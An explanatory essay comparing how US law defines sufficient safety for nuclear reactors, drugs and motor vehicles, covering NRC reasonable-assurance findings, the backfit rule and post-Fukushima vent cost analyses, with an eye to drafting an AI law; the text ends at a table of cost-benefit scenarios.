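# Legal standards of sufficient safety for drugs, reactors and vehicles, and what an AI law could take from them

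## What a legal safety standard has to decide

A legal safety standard is the test a product must meet to go on sale, begin operating or stay in use. The US Congress wrote separate standards for nuclear reactors, drugs and motor vehicles, at different times and in words that have little in common. Since 2024, legislators drafting laws for artificial intelligence have had to choose their own wording.

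For reactors, the U.S. Code's *License applications* section, from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, requires an applicant to supply enough information for the regulator to find that the plant "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public." A related section on temporary operating licenses specifies how confident the regulator must be, requiring "reasonable assurance" of that protection. For drugs, the Code forbids approval if tests do not show that the drug is safe, or if there is "a lack of substantial evidence" that it will have the effect its label claims. For vehicles, the Code's *Standards* section requires every safety standard to be practicable, meet the need for safety, and "be stated in objective terms."

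The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors and oversees them while they run. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may market new drugs. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, writes and enforces the federal motor vehicle safety standards. It issued the first of these standards in 1967.

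### Five questions

The phrases are hard to compare because each covers only part of what a regulator needs to know. They are easier to compare if we break each standard into five questions: how safe the product must be, how sure the decision-maker must be, who has to prove it, whether cost or benefit counts, and what follows from failure.

The level of safety a law requires is separate from the degree of confidence it requires that the level has been met, though the two are easily confused. For reactors, "adequate protection" is the level and "reasonable assurance" is the degree of confidence. A legislature could set either high and the other low. The drug phrase, "substantial evidence," describes the confidence required that a drug works, and separate clauses cover safety. The vehicle statute sets no general level of safety. NHTSA sets a level in each standard, which NHTSA (2020) describes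 as a minimum "threshold of performance." Confidence then comes mostly from the test, which a vehicle passes or fails.

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is thin. The FDA must refuse a drug if it has too little information to determine whether the drug is safe, so a gap in the data counts against the company. Taking an approved drug off the market is harder because the FDA has to offer a hearing and make a finding, usually based on new evidence. Unlike the FDA when it reviews a new drug, NHTSA must start a vehicle case by alleging that the maker violated a particular standard, statute or regulation.

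The three systems treat cost differently. The NRC's rule on backfits, which are new requirements for reactors it has already licensed or approved, requires the agency to justify the cost of any protection beyond the adequate level (eCFR, *Backfitting*). Cost does not affect whether a plant must reach that level, but it may affect the choice between ways of reaching it. Congress told the FDA to weigh a drug's benefits against its risks in a structured way, but price is not a statutory ground for refusing a drug. In vehicle law, cost is relevant because of the word "practicable." Jones (1988), then NHTSA's chief counsel, concluded in *The Meaning of Practicability and the Vehicle Safety Act* that court decisions require the agency to consider costs as well as benefits while treating safety as the preeminent factor.

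Finally, the consequences of failing a safety standard range from a repair to a shutdown. The NRC can refuse, modify or revoke a license. The FDA can refuse or withdraw approval, and if a drug poses an "imminent hazard", the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend approval immediately. The Secretary may not delegate that power. A carmaker whose vehicles fall short of a standard must notify owners and provide a remedy, and NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) warns of substantial civil penalties for those that don't.

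### Asking permission and certifying

Reactors and drugs need premarket approval, so a company may not sell or operate the product until an agency agrees. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Atomic Energy Act (including the Price-Anderson Act)*, the reactor provision makes it unlawful even to possess such a facility without a license, with limited exceptions. Cars are self-certified. The maker declares that the vehicle meets every applicable standard and must use "reasonable care" in doing so. NHTSA does not approve or certify any vehicle. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, the agency's compliance office tests new vehicles at random after their makers have certified them.

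If the FDA does nothing, a new drug stays off the market, whereas a new car can go on sale without any action by NHTSA. A statute can also mix the two defaults. A company that wants to test an unapproved drug on people sends the FDA its safety data and may begin 30 days later, unless the agency orders a "clinical hold." It then needs the FDA's approval before it can sell the drug.

Whether self-certification can work depends heavily on how the standard is worded. A carmaker can run a crash test and certify that a model passed, and a government laboratory can check this by repeating the test on another car of the same model. A reactor owner probably could not certify "adequate protection" in a way that an inspector could check by repeating a test, because the phrase calls for a judgment about the whole plant.

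### Performance standards and design standards

A car that runs into the back of a truck trailer can slide underneath it. A regulator could address this with a design standard, which would require a steel bar of a certain thickness at a certain height, or with a performance standard, which would require that the trailer stay out of the car's cabin in a specified crash. In 2021 Congress mostly chose a performance standard. It told the Secretary of Transportation to require rear guards designed to prevent intrusion when a car traveling at 35 miles per hour hits the trailer's rear, either at the center or with half the car's width overlapping. For a crash with only 30 percent of the car's width overlapping, Congress called for the requirement only if the Secretary determined that it would meet the ordinary tests for a vehicle standard, including that it be stated in objective terms.

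That order is a hybrid, since every covered trailer must carry a guard but the maker decides how to build it. Few regulations are purely one type or the other, according to the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University. US policy leans toward performance standards. In a 2011 executive order, President Obama told agencies to use them wherever feasible, as The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* recounts. The usual argument for them is that companies will find cheaper ways to reach a goal than a regulator would.

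The weak point in the preference for performance-based rules is measurement. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) found the case for such rules largely theoretical, and warned that they can work badly where regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. Coglianese has also distinguished narrow rules, which target one contributor to a problem, as a crash test does, from broad rules, which target the problem itself. Broad rules either impose a general duty to avoid harm or make a company manage its own risks. "Adequate protection" looks much more like a general duty than like a crash test.

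### Statutes, rules and guidance

Congress seldom writes the detailed test. It enacts a statute with a general phrase, and an agency specifies what the phrase requires by issuing a rule. The rule binds companies as law, but the agency can later amend it without going back to Congress. *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (Pierce, 2026) describes how the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies act, requires an agency to make a rule. The agency publishes a notice of what it proposes, takes public comments, and issues the final text with a concise statement of its basis and purpose. The backfit rule and each vehicle safety standard are rules of this kind.

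Guidance ranks below rules. In it an agency explains how it expects to apply the law, without creating new obligations. In 2015 Congress specified that NHTSA's safety guidelines are not binding, and that the agency cannot penalize a company for departing from one unless the company also broke a statute, a standard or another regulation. Guidance still matters in practice. In June 2026 the FDA issued a draft that moved away from its default expectation of two adequate and well-controlled studies and widened the circumstances in which one such study plus confirmatory evidence could suffice. The law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single-Trial Drug Approvals* (2026) describes the draft as a substantial revision, though the statute's phrase "substantial evidence" did not change.

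### What courts check

A company that loses before an agency can usually challenge the decision in court, and people who think the agency was too lenient often can too. Bolinder (2026) stresses that judges must first ask whether Congress gave the agency power to do what it did and, only if it did, whether the agency used that power reasonably. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges answer the first question for themselves and no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the legislature's exact wording matters more.

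The inquiry into reasonableness is called arbitrary-and-capricious review. Its leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), in which insurers challenged NHTSA's decision to rescind a rule requiring automatic seatbelts or airbags in all new cars. The U.S. Supreme Court said that its role was narrow and that a court must not substitute its judgment for the agency's, but that the agency had to examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation. The Court held that NHTSA had ignored an alternative to rescinding the rule and had relied on a factual finding that the evidence contradicted. An agency also fails this review if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or reaches a result too implausible to attribute to its expertise.

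Justice Rehnquist, writing for four justices who dissented in part, thought that a change of administration was a perfectly reasonable basis for reappraising a rule's costs and benefits. The Court may yet adopt that view. Pierce argues that the text of the Administrative Procedure Act gives *State Farm* little support, and points to a 1935 case in which the Court upheld an agency because its lawyer offered a plausible justification. The Court has not returned to that approach, and in 2025 it unanimously relied on the duty to explain a change of position in a case about the FDA. Pierce hopes it will keep the doctrine, because without it each new president could reverse the last one's rules at will.

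### Two meanings of "substantial evidence"

Courts also review an agency's findings of fact for "substantial evidence," but the term means something far weaker there than in drug law, where it means "adequate and well-controlled investigations," including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug works.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) shows how weak a standard "substantial evidence" can be. Michael Biestek, a former construction worker, had applied for disability benefits. A job expert testified that the economy held 240,000 bench-assembler jobs and 120,000 sorter jobs of a kind he could do. She based the figures partly on her own private surveys, which she declined to hand over. The Court held, six to three, that her refusal did not automatically disqualify the testimony. Substantial evidence in this sense is "more than a mere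 scintilla," enough for a reasonable mind to accept, and the threshold "is not high." A drug company could not win approval with a survey it refused to disclose to the regulator.

Both meanings of "substantial evidence" appear in the same section of the drug statute, and both put a company at a disadvantage when it appeals. Suppose the FDA refuses a drug because its trials were poorly controlled. The company needed substantial evidence in the demanding sense to win approval. When it sues, the court must accept the FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence in the lenient sense supports them, so it does not decide afresh whether the drug works.

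### "Safe" does not mean free of risk

The best-known judicial account of the word "safe" is in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene decision. Benzene, an industrial chemical present in motor fuel, causes leukemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace hazards, presumed that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise. It therefore cut the permitted concentration in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, a level it considered feasible for industry. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit.

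No opinion commanded a majority. Justice Stevens, writing for four justices on this point, reasoned that "safe" does not mean "risk-free." Few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe, though both carry some risk. OSHA therefore had to find that a workplace posed a *significant* risk, and that a change in practices could reduce it, before issuing a permanent standard. Stevens drew support from the statute's history. An early draft would have protected workers from "any" impairment of health, but Congress changed the word to "material" after a senator asked about mosquitoes in Florida.

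Only three justices joined the part of the opinion on how much risk is significant. They would have required OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. In their view, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not count as significant, while a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly inhaling gasoline vapor would be fatal. The benzene evidence fell between those figures. An industry witness had estimated at most two deaths every six years among some 30,000 exposed workers. Over a 45-year working life, that comes to at most about one worker in 2,000, which is close to the one-in-a-thousand risk. Stevens's opinion faulted OSHA for never finding that the risk was significant, and took no position on whether the evidence could support that finding.

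The same three justices allowed OSHA to act without scientific certainty. It could make cautious assumptions that risked overprotecting workers, as long as reputable scientific thought supported them. The justices also accepted that Congress can place the burden of proof elsewhere, and noted that it had required industry to prove safety in some statutes on toxic substances. The Benzene decision interprets one workplace statute, so its allocation of the burden does not carry over to reactors or drugs.

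Justice Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote on a different ground. He thought part of the statute was unconstitutional because Congress had not indicated where, between absolute safety and none, the agency should set its limit for a substance with no known safe level. Justice Stevens shared some of that concern and treated the significant-risk requirement as a way to avoid the constitutional problem. Justice Powell would have gone further and required costs to bear a reasonable relationship to benefits. The Court left that question open until the following year, when it upheld an OSHA standard for cotton dust without requiring the agency to weigh the standard's costs against its benefits.

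## Licensing a reactor: "reasonable assurance of adequate protection"

Congress never defined "adequate protection," the phrase used in Section 182 of the Atomic Energy Act, and left the regulator to decide what it means. Until 1975 the regulator was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also promoted nuclear power. The NRC then took over licensing.

The agency's regulations require "reasonable assurance" for two separate decisions. Under section 50.35, the agency can permit construction before the design is complete. It must find reasonable assurance that the company will resolve the open safety questions by the time construction ends, and that the plant can run at the proposed site without undue risk to the public. Section 50.57 requires a fuller finding before the plant starts up. The agency must then find reasonable assurance that operation will not endanger the public and will comply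 with the regulations. Since 1989 a company has also been able to apply for both permissions at once.

### The Fermi reactor and the timing of proof

In 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, formed by electric utilities and manufacturers, applied to build an experimental breeder reactor on Lake Erie, some 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reported that there was not yet enough information to give assurance that the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The AEC granted a construction permit anyway, expecting research during construction to settle the open questions. Labor unions sued, arguing that the AEC had to make the same safety finding before construction as before operation, and a federal appeals court agreed.

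The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), by seven votes to two. Justice Brennan read the Act as setting up a two-step process that let the AEC put off its definitive safety finding until the plant was built. He noted that reactor technology was changing fast and that builders might solve some problems during construction. The unions also objected that once the company had spent its money, the AEC would find it very hard to refuse an operating license. Brennan answered that the company was building at its own risk, and that the Court would not presume the AEC would neglect its duty. Justice Douglas, in dissent, thought Congress had wanted the safety question answered before construction began.

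The decision allowed the "reasonable assurance" standard to tighten over time. An agency can accept a plausible research plan at the first step and demand results at the second, provided it is willing to refuse at the second. The AEC licensed the Fermi reactor to operate in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the fuel melted, but no harmful release of radioactivity occurred. By then Congress had given the advisory committee a statutory role and required it to publish its reports on license applications, largely because of the Fermi dispute.

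### How the agency makes the finding

The NRC presumes that a plant provides adequate protection if it complies with the agency's detailed regulations on cooling systems, electrical equipment, containment, staffing and other matters, rather than asking reviewers to judge the safety of the plant as a whole. The agency stated this presumption in 1988, when it revised its rule on imposing new requirements on already licensed plants. New information can rebut the presumption by revealing a danger that the regulations don't cover.

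For much of the review, the applicant works through a list of imagined accidents, called "design basis events," such as a broken pipe or a failed pump, and shows that the plant would survive each one. For large water-cooled reactors, the list comes from the NRC's standard review plan. The calculations are deliberately pessimistic. According to the NRC's July 2026 proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, analysts who assume a substantial release of radioactive material may count only on safety-related equipment to limit the harm. This equipment must meet special requirements for quality and testing.

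The applicant carries the burden of proof throughout, including at a hearing before a licensing board, where it must normally prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence. Opponents must first raise a specific, supported objection. They can argue that the plant breaks a rule, but not that the rule is too weak, unless the Commission grants a waiver for special circumstances. As a result, parties argue about pipes, welds and inspection schedules, and seldom directly about what "adequate protection" means. An AI law could copy the phrase, but it would mean little until an agency had written comparable rules.

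### Oyster Creek and the 95 percent question

The fullest argument over how sure the NRC must be concerned Oyster Creek, a New Jersey plant that had run since 1969. A steel shell surrounded the reactor to hold in steam and radioactive material after an accident. Water had leaked into sand packed against the outside of the shell and corroded the steel. In 1992 the owner removed the sand and coated the steel with epoxy. In 2005 the plant's operator, AmerGen, asked the NRC to extend its license by 20 years.

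To renew a license, the NRC needs reasonable assurance that the plant will keep meeting its existing requirements as it ages. The steel beside the sand was originally 1.154 inches thick and needed to average 0.736 inch to avoid buckling. The thinnest area averaged about 0.800 inch by ultrasonic measurement, leaving a margin of 0.064 inch. A coalition of citizen groups argued that AmerGen would not measure the shell often enough to protect that margin, and that "reasonable assurance" should mean 95 percent confidence that the shell was thick enough.

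The choice of confidence level could have decided the case. Suppose the measured average thickness, 0.800 inch, had a standard error of 0.04 inch. The shell passes on that best estimate, but a one-sided 95 percent test subtracts 1.645 standard errors, which gives 0.734 inch, and the shell fails by 0.002 inch. With a standard error of 0.03 inch, it passes the same test.

The licensing board ruled for AmerGen, and the Commission affirmed in 2009. It held that a finding of reasonable assurance rests on sound technical judgment about the particular case and on compliance with the regulations, and is not equivalent to 95 percent confidence or any other percentage. AmerGen had promised to repeat the measurements and do a new three-dimensional analysis of the shell.

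The citizen groups then petitioned the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident in Japan, the court asked the NRC whether the disaster affected the renewal. The agency stood by its decision. In May the court denied the petition, deferring to the agency on technical matters. It set no numerical test, which left in place the Commission's refusal to name a percentage.

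That refusal is defensible because engineers had not measured the shell at random spots, so a formula that assumes random sampling could have given a precise but misleading answer. But it means outsiders cannot tell how sure the agency was, or whether it would require the same confidence for the next plant.

### The safety goals

The NRC has been more willing to put numbers on the level of safety it is aiming for. In 1986 it adopted a policy statement with two qualitative goals: nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health, and their risk to society should be comparable to or below that of competing ways of generating electricity. It then gave two numerical objectives:

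- For an average person living within about a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people living within about ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Americans at the time had a yearly risk of accidental death of about 5 in 10,000, so the limit for prompt deaths was about 5 in 10 million. Their yearly risk of dying of cancer was about 2 in 1,000, so the limit for cancer deaths was about 2 in a million. Over 45 years at that limit, a neighbor of the plant would face a risk of roughly 1 in 11,000. Three justices in the Benzene decision had suggested that a reasonable person might act on a risk of 1 in 1,000.

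Estimating deaths requires modeling weather, evacuation and the effects of radiation, so the NRC usually works with two simpler figures. Core damage frequency is the estimated yearly chance that the fuel overheats and is seriously damaged. Large early release frequency is the estimated yearly chance that a large amount of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate. The usual benchmarks are 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release.

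NRC staff showed how these benchmarks connect to the goals in a 2007 study of possible new licensing rules. They estimated that a person close to the plant would have about a 3 percent chance of dying promptly if a large early release happened. Multiplying 1 in 100,000 by 3 percent gives 3 in 10 million a year, which is inside the limit of 5 in 10 million. For cancer, they multiplied 1 in 10,000 by 0.4 percent and got 4 in 10 million, well inside the limit of 2 in a million. The benchmarks are only as reliable as those percentages, which came from studies of large water-cooled reactors. A small reactor with a different fuel could suffer "core damage" and release very little, or could have no core in the usual sense.

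None of these figures defines adequate protection. The Commission meant the goals to guide its regulations as a whole, not to be a test that each plant must pass to get a license. It believed that plants complying with its rules already gave adequate protection, and the goals described how much safety it hoped those rules would achieve. A plant can miss a goal without breaking the law, and it has to follow the rules even if its estimated risk is very low.

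Uncertainty was another reason for caution. According to Guerra and Khlaaf's report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, the first big estimate of reactor risk, published in 1975, relied on uncertain data about equipment reliability. It also overlooked several causes of accidents, including earthquakes and aging equipment. The NRC backed away from the study in 1979, but the method behind it, probabilistic risk assessment, later became standard. Even some advocates of numerical measures give them a limited role. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) concluded that a risk metric alone cannot provide reasonable assurance of adequate protection, but can contribute to that finding alongside other safety limits.

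### The rewrite of 2025 and 2026

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and speed up licensing. The agency must set "determinate and data-backed thresholds," where feasible, so that safety assessments focus on "credible, realistic risks," and must reconsider its approach to low doses of radiation. The order cannot change the wording of the Atomic Energy Act, but it can push the NRC to change the rules that largely determine what that wording means in practice.

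The NRC was already working on a large change, Part 53, a licensing route open to any reactor technology that grew out of a 2019 statute. The older rules assumed a large water-cooled plant, so designers of other reactors had to ask for exemptions from requirements that did not fit. The NRC (2026) identified 915 separate comments on its proposal and answered them in March 2026, when it completed the rule. By July it had not issued a license or other approval under Part 53, so nobody had seen how it would make the adequate-protection finding under the new rule.

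The licensing package of July 2026 is broader, with 17 sets of changes to the rules that most companies use. It would define two terms that the NRC has relied on for decades, "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event," and a draft guide called DG-1454 would attach numbers to them. The NRC's *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026), the transcript of a staff briefing on July 8, gives the thresholds:

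| Estimated frequency of the event that starts an accident | Category | How the applicant must treat it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 in 10,000 a year | Design basis event | Traditional, conservative analysis |
| From 1 in 1 million up to 1 in 10,000 a year | Beyond design basis event | Realistic assumptions and best-estimate methods |
| Below 1 in 1 million a year | Below the threshold | No regulatory treatment |

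The United States has about 95 operating reactors, so an event at the upper threshold would happen roughly once a century somewhere in the country. An event at the lower threshold would happen once in a million reactor-years, and all the world's power reactors together have run for something like 20,000. That record is too short to show how often such an event happens, so an applicant has to estimate its frequency from a model or from data on parts.

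These numbers sort events for analysis but do not cap a plant's total risk. If a designer identified 50 separate events, each just under 1 in a million, their combined frequency would be close to 1 in 20,000. How an applicant groups similar events therefore matters, and the draft guide covers grouping. The guide also has criteria that do not depend on frequency. Under one of them, any single operator action that could upset the plant and leave it in an undesirable state counts as a design basis event.

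The staff put the numbers in guidance rather than the rule so that applicants can propose and justify different thresholds. The definitions themselves would bind companies that apply six months or more after the rule takes effect. Existing plants could adopt the new approach voluntarily, but the staff intend any plant that does so to adopt all of it, including any events it adds to the plant's analysis.

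The change would loosen some requirements and tighten others, at least on paper. Kevin Coyne of the NRC told the committee that, based on a trial run, an accident in which a control rod shoots out of the reactor would probably drop to a lower category. But the loss of an important electrical supply, which happens about once in 1,000 years of operation, would join the events that a plant might have to analyze. That would be difficult for existing plants and easier for newer designs that depend less on electricity.

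Committee members were wary of relying too heavily on the estimates. Robert Martin asked about accidents in which the automatic shutdown system fails. The NRC wrote special rules for these accidents because the uncertainties were so large, and Martin worried that the analysis could become a "checkbox" if an applicant's model gave a low enough number. Jacqueline Tulip of the NRC staff replied that the special rules would remain, though a low estimate might support a request for an exemption. Another member, Thomas Roberts, pointed out that applicants already seek exemptions from the shutdown rules by citing a frequency of 1 in 100,000, even though that is ten times the proposed cutoff for ignoring an event.

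The same package would give risk estimates a larger role after licensing. A plant's owner can make a modification without asking the NRC if it causes no more than a "minimal" increase in the frequency of accidents. In 1999 the Commission did not let owners use probabilistic risk assessments to show that an increase was minimal. Under the proposal, they could do so by showing that the frequencies of core damage and large early release would change only slightly. These two measures, which began as stand-ins for a policy goal, would then help determine when an owner needs permission.

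### What is final

Part 53 is in force, and the NRC has completed at least one more reactor rule, which lets applicants use test data and analyses from demonstration reactors authorized by the Energy Department or the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War). Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (October 22, 2026) describes this as the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the executive order. Applicants must still meet every NRC requirement and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

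In November the agency also issued a direct final rule, which skips the usual proposal stage unless it draws serious objections. The rule limits the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to reviewing novel designs and other issues important to safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee, which doubted the Fermi reactor in 1956, would presumably still review a first-of-a-kind reactor like that one.

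The July licensing package, its draft guide and the radiation proposal published alongside them all appear to be still pending in early December 2026. NRC staff had hoped to finish the package and guide by the end of the year, and the executive order had asked for final rules by late November.

### Dropping "as low as reasonably achievable"

NRC rules limit a worker's radiation dose, normally to 5 rem a year, and a member of the public's to 0.1 rem. For about 50 years they have also required companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). If a plant's workers receive 1 rem a year and cheap shielding would halve that, the plant should install the shielding even though the dose is already far below the limit.

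ALARA follows from the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, so no dose is free of risk. The executive order calls both flawed. The proposal would replace ALARA with a "graded approach" in which companies must take stricter precautions as doses approach the limit. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) notes that the dose limits would still rest on the linear model.

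NRC chairman Ho Nieh argues that the change would give reactor designers more certainty. A company designing a new reactor has to decide how much shielding to install, and Nieh says that ALARA gives it "a moving target" because people disagree about what is reasonable. At present an inspector can question whether a plant's goals for reducing doses are ambitious enough. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects inspectors to concentrate on compliance with the limits instead, and it also expects litigation.

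### Has the safety standard changed?

The NRC maintains that it has not. Its radiation proposal would keep "reasonable assurance of adequate protection," according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation ‘as low as is reasonably’* (2026), and Nieh has described the radiation rule and its purpose as a matter of clarity. But when the NRC (2026) announced the licensing package, he said it "strips out" what he called "unnecessary conservatism."

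Whether Nieh is right depends on what counts as the standard. The statute has not changed, and the basic dose limits would stay the same. But because the NRC presumes that compliance with its rules gives adequate protection, a company that follows looser rules gets the same legal finding for doing less. The public loses nothing if the requirements the agency removes were unnecessary, but plants become less safe if some of them protected against errors in the risk estimates.

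The claim needs some qualification on radiation. Pillsbury's summary describes a provision that would let a company authorize a worker to receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if the worker had enough unused dose from an earlier year. Doses could also rise toward the limits without anyone breaking a rule. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, reports the NRC's response that the limits are well below the levels associated with health effects. That would reassure someone who believes low doses are harmless, but someone who accepts the linear model would expect a few additional cancers and would want to know what benefit the country was getting in return.

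Guerra and Khlaaf, writing before the July proposals, object that governments are discarding long-established safety thresholds without evidence or a tested replacement. Their criticism applies better to ALARA than to the dose limits, whose scientific basis the NRC has so far left unchanged. It applies only partly to DG-1454, because the trial run added events as well as removing them.

They also argue that political pressure will distort how the agency weighs costs and benefits as it loses its independence. This is a serious concern because the commissioners largely decide what "adequate protection" means. Days before the NRC published its July proposals, the Supreme Court ruled that the president can, in certain circumstances, remove members of independent commissions.

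## The backfit rule: ordering changes to licensed reactors

Most American reactors received their licenses decades ago, and engineers have learned much about accidents since then. If the NRC wants a plant's owner to add equipment or change a procedure because of that knowledge, it must follow the backfit rule, section 50.109 of its regulations. The rule determines when the agency must ignore the cost of a change and when cost can prevent it.

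A backfit can be a change to a plant's equipment, design or operating procedures, or to the organization that runs it. Under the eCFR text, the change may come from a new regulation or from a new staff interpretation of an old one, so the rule still applies when the agency leaves a regulation unchanged but reads it more strictly.

### The procedure

A 2020 draft of the NRC's *Backfitting Guidelines* breaks the decision into five questions, which the staff take in order:

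1. Is the action excluded from the rule?
2. Does it affect a company that the rule protects?
3. Does it amount to a backfit?
4. Does an exception apply?
5. If not, would the change substantially increase protection, at a cost that the increase justifies?

The opening questions screen out actions that need no justification under the rule. One example, from *Backfitting Guidelines* (Allison, Conran and Trottier, 1990), the first edition of the same manual, is a change in how many copies of a safety report a company must submit. The rule also does not cover requirements that Congress imposes by statute or suggestions that a company is free to ignore.

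The exceptions matter most, because they take cost out of the decision. They cover three situations:

- The change brings a plant into compliance with its license, with the NRC's rules or orders, or with the owner's own written commitments.
- The change is necessary to ensure adequate protection. In this case the NRC has no discretion and must order it.
- The NRC is defining or redefining how much protection counts as adequate.

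Suppose an owner has promised in writing to test a pump every month but tests it every three months. The NRC can order monthly tests without considering the cost. If the staff later decide that weekly tests would be better, they must either show that adequate protection requires them or justify the expense.

The agency must document its reasons for using an exception, although in an emergency it can issue the order first and document them afterwards. If no exception applies, the staff must prepare a backfit analysis. It covers the change in accident risk to the public, radiation doses to workers, the cost of installation and lost operating time, and whether the plant's age or design makes the change less useful.

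The analysis must show that the change would substantially increase protection and that the increase justifies the cost. In 1993 the Commission explained that "substantial" means "important or significant in a large amount, extent, or degree." It added that it did not want this reading to block worthwhile improvements, and that the staff could rely on arguments they could not quantify, including consistency with international standards.

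### Two lawsuits over cost

The rule took this shape because of two lawsuits by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Before 1985, the NRC could require a backfit if it would substantially increase protection. That year the agency also began requiring that the benefits justify the costs, except for changes needed to ensure that a plant posed "no undue risk" to public health.

The group argued that the new rule let cost influence decisions about basic safety, and in 1987 the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia struck the rule down. According to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a summary of the decision, the court relied on two sections of the Atomic Energy Act. Section 182 requires adequate protection and does not mention cost. The judges noted that Congress knows how to tell an agency to consider cost, and that the old Atomic Energy Commission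 had read the section as excluding it. They barred the agency from considering cost both when setting the standard and when enforcing it at a particular plant.

Section 161 lets the NRC order precautions "to protect health or to minimize danger to life or property." The court read this as a power to go beyond adequate protection. Since the agency does not have to use this power, it may consider cost when deciding whether to do so.

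The 1985 rule failed because it did not clearly separate these two powers. Its exceptions were vague, and the NRC had indicated that it might consider cost when deciding what level of protection was adequate. One judge agreed with the result but thought much of the opinion was unnecessary because he saw no disagreement between the two sides about section 182.

The NRC issued a revised rule in 1988 that kept the cost test but stated the exceptions explicitly. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued again, objecting, among other things, that the agency still had not defined "adequate protection." The same court upheld the rule in 1989.

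Reactor law has had two tiers since then. The NRC sets and enforces a minimum standard, adequate protection, without regard to cost. Above that minimum, it may order improvements only if they are substantial and worth their cost.

Nobody has defined adequate protection, so an agency can classify an expensive change as an improvement if it is reluctant to impose it, or as essential if it badly wants it. NRC staff warned against the latter in a 2012 paper, writing that the agency should decide what adequate protection requires independently of cost, and should not invoke it because a proposal has failed the cost test.

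### Filtered vents after Fukushima

That warning came in a dispute over an old type of General Electric reactor. Its containment, the structure that holds in steam and radioactive material after an accident, comes in two versions, Mark I and Mark II. Both are fairly small, so pressure can build quickly, and operators may need to open a vent to keep the structure from bursting. Wright (2013), in *NRC Hearing on Filtered Containment Vents*, notes that five of the six reactors at Fukushima had Mark I containments and attributes widespread contamination there to releases through unfiltered vents. The United States had 31 reactors with Mark I or Mark II containments, at 20 sites.

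In March 2012, a year after the accident, the NRC ordered the owners of these reactors to install reliable vents, meant to help operators cool the reactor before the fuel melted. The agency treated the vents as necessary for adequate protection, so they did not have to pass a cost test.

The vents ordered in March 2012 had no filters and did not have to work in the heat, pressure and radiation that would follow if the fuel melted anyway. In November 2012 the staff sent the commissioners a paper, SECY-12-0157, comparing several options. It gave rough cost estimates for two of them: about $2 million per reactor for a tougher vent that would keep working after a meltdown, and about $15 million for the same vent with a filter. Some outsiders thought the filtered vent could cost two or three times that estimate.

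The NRC's *Evaluation of Options*, an enclosure to that paper, put the chance of a relevant accident at 2 in 100,000 per reactor per year. The 31 reactors had an average of 25 years left on their licenses, so the chance of one such accident among them in that time was roughly 1.5 percent.

The staff measured harm to the public in person-rem, the sum of the doses that everyone receives. If 1,000 people each receive 0.1 rem, the total is 100 person-rem. In one scenario, the containment burst and people within 50 miles received 310,000 person-rem. After weighting the possible accidents by their probability, the staff estimated an average of 10.2 person-rem a year from each reactor without the new equipment and 2.0 with a filtered vent. The filtered vent would therefore avert 8.2 person-rem a year at each reactor.

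NRC guidance valued each person-rem at $2,000. The staff multiplied 8.2 by $2,000 and then by 17.6, which converts 25 years of annual benefits into a present value at a discount rate of 3 percent. The result was about $290,000 per reactor. They added $19,000 for lower doses to workers, $600,000 for less property damage outside the plant and $430,000 for less damage on the site.

Those benefits total about $1.3 million. The filtered vent would cost $15 million to install and $1.1 million to maintain, plus a small amount for the NRC's own work. By this calculation, its costs would be about 12 times its benefits.

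The staff then assumed that accidents were ten times as frequent and doubled the value of a person-rem to $4,000, a figure the agency was already considering.

| Assumptions | Net benefit per reactor, tougher vent | Net benefit per reactor, vent with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimates | −$1.3 million | −$14.8 million |
| $4,000 per person-rem | −$1.1 million | −$14.5 million |
| Accidents ten times as frequent | +$5.7 million | −$2.7 million |
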